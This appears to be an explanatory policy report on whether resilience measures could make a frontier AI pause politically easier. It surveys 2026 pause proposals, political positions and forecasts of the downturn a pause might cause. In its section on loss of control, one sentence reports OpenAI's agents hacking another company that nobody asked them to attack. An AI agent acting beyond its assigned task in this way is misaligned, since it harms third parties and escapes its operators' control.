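# Can economic resilience measures make a frontier AI pause politically easier to adopt?

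## What would a frontier AI pause stop, and who wants one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training stronger ones. A pause on frontier AI is a binding, temporary stop to training models above some level of capability or computing power. People could keep using existing models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than a thousand business leaders and researchers signed an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop.

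By the autumn of 2026, several members of the US Congress wanted to write a pause into law. Companies were putting large sums into AI investment (data centres, chips, power supply and the related software and research). Many people who feared advanced AI also feared that stopping it would end the boom and cause a recession. A government might be readier to order a pause if it had good resilience measures in place, which are policies adopted before or during a downturn to limit the harm to households, firms and banks. Unemployment insurance is the most familiar example. How much harm a pause would do depends on what it stops, and people use the word "pause" loosely for at least five different proposals.

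### Five proposals, and what each would stop

A pause proposal can, at least on paper, halt one of three activities and leave the others alone. AI companies train models by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips until a model can do useful work. They then run the finished models for paying customers. They, or the very large cloud companies (hyperscalers), also pay for the data centres where training and running models take place.

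| Proposal | Training stronger models | Using existing models | Building data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal pause | Stops above a threshold, for a time | Goes on | Stays legal |
| Pacing | Goes on, more slowly | Goes on | Goes on |
| Data centre moratorium | Goes on in existing centres | Goes on | Stops |
| One company's own pause | Stops at that company | Goes on | Goes on |
| Ban on superintelligence | Stops for good above a line | Goes on, unless a model is already over the line | Stays legal |

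The words "on paper" matter most in the last column. A company barred from training its next model has less reason to build a data center for it, so a training pause could slow construction even if no law forbids building.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have drafted the most prominent proposal for a legal pause, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and review procedures. The pause would have no fixed end date, so its cost is hard to estimate. Congress and the agency might need a year, or much longer. Sanders and Casar's summary also gives no numerical threshold for "advanced." After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and win approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI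 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Investors would have to price in a licensing system as well as a gap in training.

Pacing means slowing frontier progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. Its chief promoter is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wants companies to take enough time to align their models (to make them reliably do what their developers intend) and outside evaluators to confirm the work. He expects progress to still seem fast, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He says he saw little point in the 2023 letter because models were then too weak for researchers to use the extra time to learn much about dangerous behaviour.

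In November, Amodei (2026) nonetheless called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. He does want legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever stronger successors.

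A moratorium on data centres would do almost the opposite of a training pause. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March 2026, would halt the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts whose equipment either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal review of AI products, electricity bills and union jobs, and had expressly ended the moratorium.

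That draft does not stop a company from training a new model in a data centre it already has, but spending on data centres would stop at once. The definition counts server racks as part of the data centre, so putting new chips into an old building would probably count as an upgrade, and chip purchases would fall along with building work. A moratorium might well do more economic damage in its first year than a training pause would, while slowing frontier AI development less.

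A single company can also stop alone. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to do so and reminding them of their own pledges. OpenAI had promised to halt development if capabilities reached a "critical" level, until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta had said something similar. Anthropic had made its own commitment in 2023 but withdrew it in February, according to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies Pause AI Development in the Interest of Humanity*. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable models in late September. A company that stops alone bears most of the loss, because customers and investors can move to its rivals, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Sanders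 cites the remark in the findings of the March bill.

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, which it defines more broadly than usual. The definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and banning only that would cost little today because nobody has built it.

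The word "match" could extend the ban to products already on sale. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning. If he is right, a regulator could apply the ban to Astra. Casar also pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, Roll Call reported. On a broad reading, the ban would remove revenue that companies already earn, which a training pause would not.

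### Loss of control, share prices and recessions

Most of these proposals stem from a worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. This differs from misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, and it does not require the system to be malicious. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, may pursue a goal by means that nobody wanted, and may get far before its owners notice. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company that nobody had asked them to attack.

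The economic worry also covers two different events, a fall in share prices and a recession. A fall in share prices lowers the value of claims on companies, while a recession is a broad fall in output, income and employment that lasts for months. Falling share prices can lead to a recession, since households that feel poorer tend to spend less (the wealth effect) and firms with cheap shares find it harder to raise money, but often they don't. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than a fifth in a day, and the next US recession didn't begin until 1990.

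A pause would very probably cut the share prices of companies whose value rests on models they have yet to train. A fall in share prices would not be enough to show that the pause had caused a recession. Job losses and investment losses also have different remedies. Unemployment insurance helps an electrician who loses a job on a data centre site, but does not cover a shareholder's losses.

### The politics of autumn 2026

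Members of Congress called for a pause before the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, citing the summer's incidents (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The same day, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, the state legislators behind some of the strictest American AI laws, asked the companies to slow down (*Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, 2026). A week later the issue entered the midterm campaign in Michigan, where Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed backed a pause (Common Dreams, *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*, 2026).

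Amodei published the first of his two essays over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. In it he proposes three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, both responded favourably, though they were endorsing pacing rather than a pause.

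Some critics distrusted the companies' own proposals to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a slowdown could also help the leading companies delay stricter laws, hold back smaller competitors and recoup their spending. Such motives do not make the safety argument wrong, but if they are real, a coordinated slowdown would hurt the leading companies less than one might assume.

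President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately because he feared losing ground to China, but calls for one continued, some from unlikely allies. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, both called for tighter limits at a conference in Washington. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, while Bannon wanted executive action because he thought Congress was too slow. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

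Trump repeated his position before the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He has also answered calls for a slowdown with the phrase "Golden Goose", which suggests a concern with money more than rivalry. In the fable, the owner kills the goose that lays golden eggs and gets no more of them.

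Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Casar conceded that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that favours an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban.

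The White House offered a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. By Amodei's account, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The accord has no legal force and obliges nobody to stop training or building, so it carries little economic risk. But it also gives little assurance to anyone who thinks that companies under competitive pressure will not restrain themselves.

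The debate continued after the November midterm elections. On 6 December Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. Her proposal combines a pause on training with a moratorium on data centre construction, and she defends it on national security grounds. Halting chip sales would partly answer Trump's objection, since it would slow China as well.

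### The claim in four links

The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill contains no provision for a downturn. Warren has come closer to connecting a pause with preparation for one. In an April 2026 speech, she urged Congress to prepare for a possible AI crash with reforms to protect families, workers and small businesses (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She had in mind a debt-driven bubble that might burst without any pause. The same preparation might also make a government more willing to risk a crash for the sake of safety, a claim that depends on four links.

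1. A pause would cause a downturn, or make one worse. If it would not, there is little to cushion, and supporters of a pause would do better to say so.
2. Fear of this downturn deters politicians who would otherwise back a pause. The objections of September 2026 leave this open, because the one that Trump and Amodei shared concerned authoritarian rivals, and only the "Golden Goose" clearly suggests an economic motive.
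3. Resilience measures would shrink the downturn, or shrink the fear of it. These can come apart: a measure may work well without anyone believing in it beforehand, or may calm people and then fail.
4. Less fear would bring more support. A politician who no longer expects a recession may still oppose a pause because of China, because of the benefits of AI, or because the danger seems remote.

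## How could a pause turn into a recession?

A pause on training would put few people out of work immediately, because AI companies could keep selling their existing models. It would lead to a recession only if the damage spread to the much larger sums that companies spend on buildings and equipment, or to spending by households that own shares. The damage could spread through cancelled investment, falling share prices, losses on loans, lost productivity, and lost sales in the countries that make the hardware. A pause would cause some of these directly, but others would happen only if investors lost faith in AI as a whole.

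### How the damage would spread

Investment would probably fall early, as companies ordered fewer chips and servers for training, and then fewer buildings, cooling systems and power lines to support them. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about 2.5% of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026). A pause on training would remove only part of this spending, because companies also build data centres to run models for customers, which would stay legal, and they could use chips meant for training to serve more customers. The size of the cut would depend on how much of the planned capacity was for training, and on whether companies expected the pause to be short enough to keep building through it. These losses would cause others, since an electrician who loses a construction job spends less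 in local shops. Economists call the total effect of each lost dollar the multiplier.

Share prices could fall faster than investment, and households would then spend less because they had less wealth (the wealth effect). Bigot and Espic, cited in Menzie Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, and that rising share prices accounted for about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025. Much of the new wealth depends on AI. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Wages rose by only 0.6% in total, after inflation, in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Baker, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026), while consumption rose 2.5%, so wages can't explain the spending.

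Loan losses are the most likely way for a moderate downturn to become severe. Developers can borrow against data centres, the chips in them and the contracts to rent them out. If a pause made computing capacity worth less, some borrowers would default, leaving lenders with collateral that had lost value, and those lenders might then lend less to firms outside AI. Whether this happens depends on how much of the boom is financed by debt. When the internet boom ended in 2000 and 2001, shareholders bore most of the losses and the banks survived, whereas in 2008 the losses fell on lenders and each default weakened other firms.

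Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, made this comparison in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a set of briefing notes based on data up to the end of 2025. He thought the AI boom looked more like the internet boom, because companies were paying for most of it out of profits. That is less true now. In a conversation recorded in November and published by Krugman (2026) as *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Jared Bernstein said borrowing was an added worry that had not quite been there a year earlier. Krugman agreed that the established companies' cash flow no longer covered their investment.

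The productivity lost to a pause would matter later. Bivens compares two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu's modest forecast is 0.15 percentage points a year for a decade. Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5 points, about a third of which would replace gains from other technology. If all of those gains depended on new models, a year's delay would reduce output by between 0.15% and 1%. The loss in the first year would almost certainly be smaller, because most firms don't yet make much use of existing models. In the same conversation, Furman suggested that few users need new models, which he compared to cars that go 1,000 miles an hour.

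But both forecasts are older than the models of 2026. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, also points out that the gains could be considerably larger if AI speeds up innovation. A pause would postpone that progress. Even so, slower productivity growth isn't a recession, because it makes people poorer than they would have been without putting them out of work this year. It would do damage fastest through share prices, since investors have already paid for some of the gains.

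A fall in chip orders would directly affect Taiwan and South Korea, whatever American shareholders thought about the future of AI. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs says American AI investment adds to Taiwanese and Korean GDP, "but not really that much to U.S. GDP" (Tom's Guide, *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*). Two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). An American pause would not end all of these exports, since other countries also invest in AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with just under $600 billion of it in the United States.

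### What share prices did when limits looked likelier

Investors reacted very differently to two milder events. On Monday 14 September 2026, after Amodei's first essay and the friendly replies from Altman and Musk, the Nasdaq fell 1% (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than 3%, but Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains the split by noting that some companies need AI investment to continue forever, while others could profit by cutting it. If so, a limit on training would hurt hardware sellers first and might even help some of their buyers.

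In November the fall was far larger. After voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large American companies dropped 4.4% in a sell-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia fell 9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of value in a day (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. In the credit market, the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, rose to a record.

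The comparison between the two episodes is imperfect. In September investors were reading essays about voluntary pacing, which Trump rejected almost at once, whereas the November votes could change the law. Investors might have reacted much worse to a binding pause on training than they did to the essays. Still, the difference is what one would expect, because a limit on construction directly removes spending, while a limit on training removes it only if companies decide they no longer need the capacity.

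| Channel | Would a training pause set it off directly? | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | Partly, through chips and sites meant for training | Companies expect little demand for existing models |
| Share prices and household spending | Mostly for chip makers and AI companies | Investors mark down AI as a whole |
| Losses on loans | Only where repayment depends on training | Computing capacity loses value everywhere |
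| Productivity | Yes, but slowly | The pause lasts for years |
| Asian exporters | Yes, through fewer chip orders | Hyperscalers cut other orders as well |

Investors can also lose confidence in AI without a pause. On 4 December the Nasdaq lost nearly 2% and Nvidia more than 7% because investors doubted that AI sales could cover the cost of the infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). A pause ordered in such a market might turn doubt into panic, and people might also blame it for a fall that would have happened anyway.

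### How much of US growth comes from AI?

People who expect a pause to cause a deep recession often point to AI's share of economic growth. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in the St. Louis Fed analysis *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, estimate that AI contributed 0.97 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 39% of the total. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November 2026 that AI investment had added about 1.3 points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

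The contribution of any kind of spending to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Bivens gives the example of data centre construction, which grew by about 40% in a year but made up only 0.1% of GDP, so it added just 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth. Computers and software make up much larger shares of GDP. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%.

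GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million under investment and subtract $100 million under imports, so the purchase doesn't change US GDP, and neither would cancelling it.

Estimates that subtract imports are mostly lower, but they vary considerably. Soto and colleagues put the contribution at 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Turkish news site Harici. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives 0.4 points for 2025, or 0.6 if official statistics had measured the investment fully. Goldman Sachs puts the net contribution at about 0.1 points. Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter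 of 2026, but this calculation leaves out data centre construction.

Much of the disagreement arises because the national accounts have no line for AI. Economists have to use categories that also include office computers and ordinary power stations, then guess how much of the imported equipment went into data centres. A large shipment of servers can also sharply lower the net figure for a quarter, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence.

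AI investment's share of GDP growth can also understate the economic cost of a pause, because it reflects only the yearly change in spending, while a sudden stop would remove all of that spending. Suppose AI investment, net of imports, rises from 0.1% of GDP to 0.2% in a year, adding 0.1 percentage points to growth. If it stays at 0.2% the next year, it adds nothing to growth, but if it falls to zero, it subtracts 0.2 points, twice what it added the year before.

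Furman avoids this problem by estimating how large GDP would be today without the boom. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model of the American economy, and counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. He estimated that the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Adding the gains in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%, with unemployment about 0.3 points lower. Some of that support may fade even without a pause, since Goldman Sachs economists think the boost is close to its peak (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Any such fading should be counted in the baseline rather than attributed to a pause.

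### A worked example

Suppose a pause removed all the AI investment above the earlier trend. This is a harsh assumption, because companies would still need to run their existing models. Furman puts this extra investment at 1.3% of GDP, or $440 billion a year with GDP at about $34 trillion. Naively subtracting it would lower GDP by the full 1.3%.

About 75% of the money goes on imports, by Furman's assumption. Cancelling it would therefore cut imports by about $330 billion and American production by about $110 billion:

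$440 billion × (1 − 0.75) = $110 billion, or 0.3% of GDP.

This leaves out the multiplier, which would make the loss larger, and any cut in interest rates, which would make it smaller. Different kinds of spending also vary widely around the average, as the import shares in Furman's simulation show.

| $100 billion less spent on | Fall in imports | Fall in US production |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | about $90 billion | about $10 billion |
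| Communications equipment | about $80 billion | about $20 billion |
| Data centre construction | about $10 billion | about $90 billion |

A dollar cut from construction thus reduces American production about nine times as much as a dollar cut from computers. A pause that led companies to buy fewer chips but finish their buildings would do little direct harm to American output. If companies abandoned the building sites, the direct harm per dollar cut would be much greater and would fall on construction workers.

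### Shares may matter more than data centres

Bivens argues that the wealth effect supports the economy more than the investment does. He considers what would happen if the ratio of share prices to company earnings fell to 30 from about 40, which is far above its long-run average. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so a fall of a quarter would cost them $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $200 billion less, or about 0.65% of GDP.

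He measures AI investment using spending on equipment, software, research, data centres and power, which added an average of 0.4 percentage points to annual growth from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. He attributes the difference of about 0.35 points to AI, before subtracting imports. In the slides for the same briefing, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, he adds the two effects to get about 1% of GDP. He estimates sustainable growth at under 2%, so he calls a shock of that size "halfway to recession".

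The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the 0.65% is a loss from a hypothetical fall in all share prices, while the 0.35 points are a past contribution to growth. Bivens himself says that AI companies account for only 50–60% of the rise in share prices since 2022. Prices might also take more than a year to fall. But other work supports a similar conclusion. In Furman's simulation, which treats both effects the same way, the share boom matters at least as much as the buildout. Chinn calculated in August that if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower (Econbrowser 2026, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*).

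The two effects are also linked, because both AI investment and share prices depend on expected profits. A collapse in share prices would therefore "almost certainly" pull down much of the investment as well, Bivens writes in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*. So a pause that investors saw as a delay might do little economic damage, while one they saw as the end of the AI boom could cause harm through nearly every channel at once.

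### Would workers and capital find other uses?

In September 2026 a reader asked the American commentator Matthew Yglesias whether an AI slowdown would burst the bubble, sink the economy and so force politicians to keep racing. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) objected that such fears rest on "partial equilibrium" thinking, which changes one thing and holds the rest of the economy fixed. People see that data centres supplied a large share of growth, subtract it, and conclude that growth would have been far lower without them. He thinks the workers, materials and money now going into AI would otherwise be put to other uses.

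In a well-known calculation, Furman found that investment in information processing equipment and software supplied 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He similarly warned that the economy would probably still have grown without that investment, partly because interest rates would have been lower (Hill, 2025, *Data center investment drives US economy growth*).

AI appears to be taking resources from other uses. Construction other than data centres, power and housing fell 13% in a year, according to Furman, and factory building fell 22%. Builders earn more than twice the margin on data centres that they do on other projects. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. Mortgage rates have also risen by more than a percentage point in a year. If data centre construction stopped, some of its workers could build houses instead, and the Federal Reserve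 would have reason to cut interest rates, which would help people buy them.

It is less clear how much other investment would return. Tariffs, deportations and policy uncertainty have also held it back, as Bivens notes, and they would continue to do so after data-centre investment fell. Goldman Sachs economists found in August that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, and had perhaps cut their investment by $10 billion (Axios 2026, *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*). They concluded that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the amount of other activity it displaces. The smaller contribution to growth is reassuring for supporters of a pause, but if AI has displaced little other activity, ending the boom would make little room for anything else.

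Even if the economy eventually recovered fully, it would take time. A company can cancel a data centre in a week, but a housing developer needs land, permits, a loan and buyers, and some of the workers would have to move to another state. Interest rate cuts usually take a year or more to have most of their effect. After the internet boom, US unemployment rose from about 4% at the end of 2000 to more than 6% in mid-2003, although the recession had ended in November 2001. A pause could therefore leave many people out of work for a year or two while causing almost no long-run loss.

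A temporary pause might even slow the adjustment. Contractors who expect building to resume in six months have reason to keep their crews and wait. A pause without a fixed end, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, would leave them unsure how long to wait. Chinn adds that a disorderly fall in markets would raise uncertainty, which makes firms and households put off spending.

Yglesias's objection is also stronger for investment than for the wealth effect. Stopping a data centre project frees electricians who can build something else, but a fall in share prices frees no workers and leaves households with less to spend, including on the new houses those electricians might have built. Lower interest rates or public spending would have to replace the lost spending.

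## How large would the downturn be?

A pause could reduce US economic growth by as little as about 0.3 percentage points, which few people would notice, or cause a recession in which output shrinks over a whole year. The size of the downturn would depend mostly on how far share prices fell. This range is less informative than it looks because forecasters have mostly modelled a boom that ends when investors lose faith in AI. Only one detailed estimate seems to consider governments stopping the training of new models.

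### A two-year pause starting in 2028

Peter McCluskey, an American investor, published that estimate in May 2026 on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He wanted to know what a pause would do to his own portfolio and how much political opposition it would meet. In his scenario, job losses and some alarming accidents lead governments to decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts every data centre above a certain power. Spending on training drops by 90% at once, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. Companies can still run existing models, and they run more of them because computing capacity has become cheaper.

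The model compares the revenue AI companies could expect up to 2040 with and without the pause. It then adjusts the price investors pay for a dollar of earnings, which depends on expected growth and interest rates. McCluskey adds a brief overreaction, as nervous investors sell and lenders call in loans used to buy shares. In the model, the S&P 500 immediately falls 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion, and is still 17.6% below its starting level after a year.

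| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Change at once | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |

Companies outside AI recover almost completely, so after a year AI companies account for 98% of the remaining loss. Lower interest rates probably explain much of the recovery, since they make borrowing cheaper for companies outside AI. McCluskey expects rates to reach about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

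He also changed his assumptions one at a time to see how much each mattered. In the middle case the S&P 500 falls 27.8% and the hyperscalers 34.1%. The table gives the mildest and harshest results for each assumption.

| Assumption varied | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | −22.5% to −31.8% | −26.8% to −40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | −22.2% to −31.2% | −26.3% to −38.9% |
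| How fast computing capacity could grow | −24.1% to −30.8% | −29.0% to −38.4% |
| How strictly governments regulate AI after the pause | −24.5% to −30.3% | −29.5% to −37.7% |
| Length of the pause (one to four years) | −27.5% to −29.6% | −33.7% to −36.7% |
| How many easy improvements remain in AI | −27.1% to −28.4% | −33.2% to −34.9% |

When McCluskey varied the first two assumptions together, the fall in the S&P 500 ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. The fall could be smaller than 18.9%, because all of these results rest on a very bullish view of AI. He assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, fast enough to double an economy in less than three years. AI revenue would grow from $350 billion in 2025 to about $200 trillion in 2040, far more than the world produces today at market exchange rates. With the pause, it would reach $26 trillion.

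McCluskey offers the 30% growth figure mainly as a guess at what investors will believe by 2028, and he thinks growth could be higher. If investors expect much less, they have less to lose from a pause. But he also assumes that share prices are not in a bubble before the pause. If they are, a pause could cause a larger fall than his model predicts, and a lasting one.

McCluskey's printed results also include an "implied" loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector. Shareholders can't lose that much, because it is nearly twelve times the value of the whole S&P 500 in the same model. The losses for the separate groups do add up to $20 trillion, so this figure may not affect the headline result, but it is a reason to be careful with the details. McCluskey also calls some of his own assumptions "fairly arbitrary".

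The model predicts share prices, not output or jobs, which is its biggest limitation for judging whether a pause would cause a recession. Much of the fall in share prices comes from losing profits that investors had expected in the 2030s, which does not by itself put anyone out of work in 2028. In the first year of the pause, AI revenue in the model falls from $930 billion to $911 billion instead of rising to $1.52 trillion, so the companies mostly lose expected growth rather than existing business.

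### What forecasters expect if the boom ends by itself

Estimates of lost output come from scenarios in which the market falls. The IMF modelled one in April 2026, called "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues". In it, investors conclude that AI will raise productivity less than they had hoped, and companies cut their spending on technology. The IMF added up the damage in three layers.

| Layer | What the IMF assumed | Result, compared with the baseline |
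|---|---|---|
| Investment | Total US investment falls 3% | US output 0.3% lower in 2026 and 0.6% lower in 2027 |
| Shares and credit | US shares fall 20% and others 15%; US companies pay 0.75 points more to borrow | US consumption lower by 1% of GDP; world output 0.6–0.7% lower |
| Government bonds and the dollar | Long-term borrowing costs governments more; investors want fewer US assets | World output a further 0.3% lower, from borrowing costs alone |
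| All three | | In 2026, US output 1.5% lower, euro area 1%, China 0.3%, world 1.2% |

In the first year, the cut in investment accounts for only a fifth of the American loss relative to the baseline, which is the path the economy is forecast to take without the event. Nearly all the rest comes from falling share prices and higher borrowing costs. So if a pause led companies to cut investment but didn't lower share prices or raise borrowing costs, the IMF's figures would imply a fairly small loss.

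The IMF also assumed that central banks would respond as usual and that automatic stabilisers would work. Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits, such as unemployment insurance, that support spending in a downturn without a new law. The 1.5% is therefore the damage that remains after these responses, and a government that wanted to reduce it further would need additional measures.

An economy can be 1.5% below its baseline and still be growing. In October the IMF forecast US growth of 2.3% in 2026 and 2027, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. If the whole 1.5% loss came within one year, growth would drop to about 0.8%. A recession would still be possible, since the US economy grew by about 1% in 2001 even though it was in recession from March to November.

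The October baseline also assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. If it does, people would blame a pause for some of the fall in investment that the forecast already includes.

The IMF has published bleaker figures over the year. In January it estimated that a fall in AI investment and technology shares could take 0.4 percentage points off world growth in 2026, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026). By October, its worst case was a loss of up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. The two scenarios differ in date and severity, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the change suggests that the IMF's economists take a severe downturn more seriously than they did in January.

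In September, the credit rating agency Fitch Ratings modelled a harsher fall in share prices. Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction* summarises the scenario, in which US shares drop 35% over six months, shares elsewhere drop 15%, and investors lose confidence. The US economy shrinks by 0.6% in 2027, with second-quarter output 1.5% lower than a year earlier. World growth falls below 1%. Canada and Mexico, which sell much of their output to the US, each lose more than 2% of GDP. Fitch expects central banks to respond by cutting interest rates, but warns that the damage would be larger if credit tightened more than it assumed.

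Capital Economics, a research firm, was much less worried in November. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, thinks a pullback in AI investment is unlikely to cause a recession as long as demand for AI services stays firm. The adjustment would be gradual because data centres take a long time to build and developers would keep working on those they had started. The effect on the US would also be softened because much of the equipment is imported and technology companies have not hired many people they might then lay off. His colleague Neil Shearing estimates that the pullback would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, with Taiwan and South Korea more exposed, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

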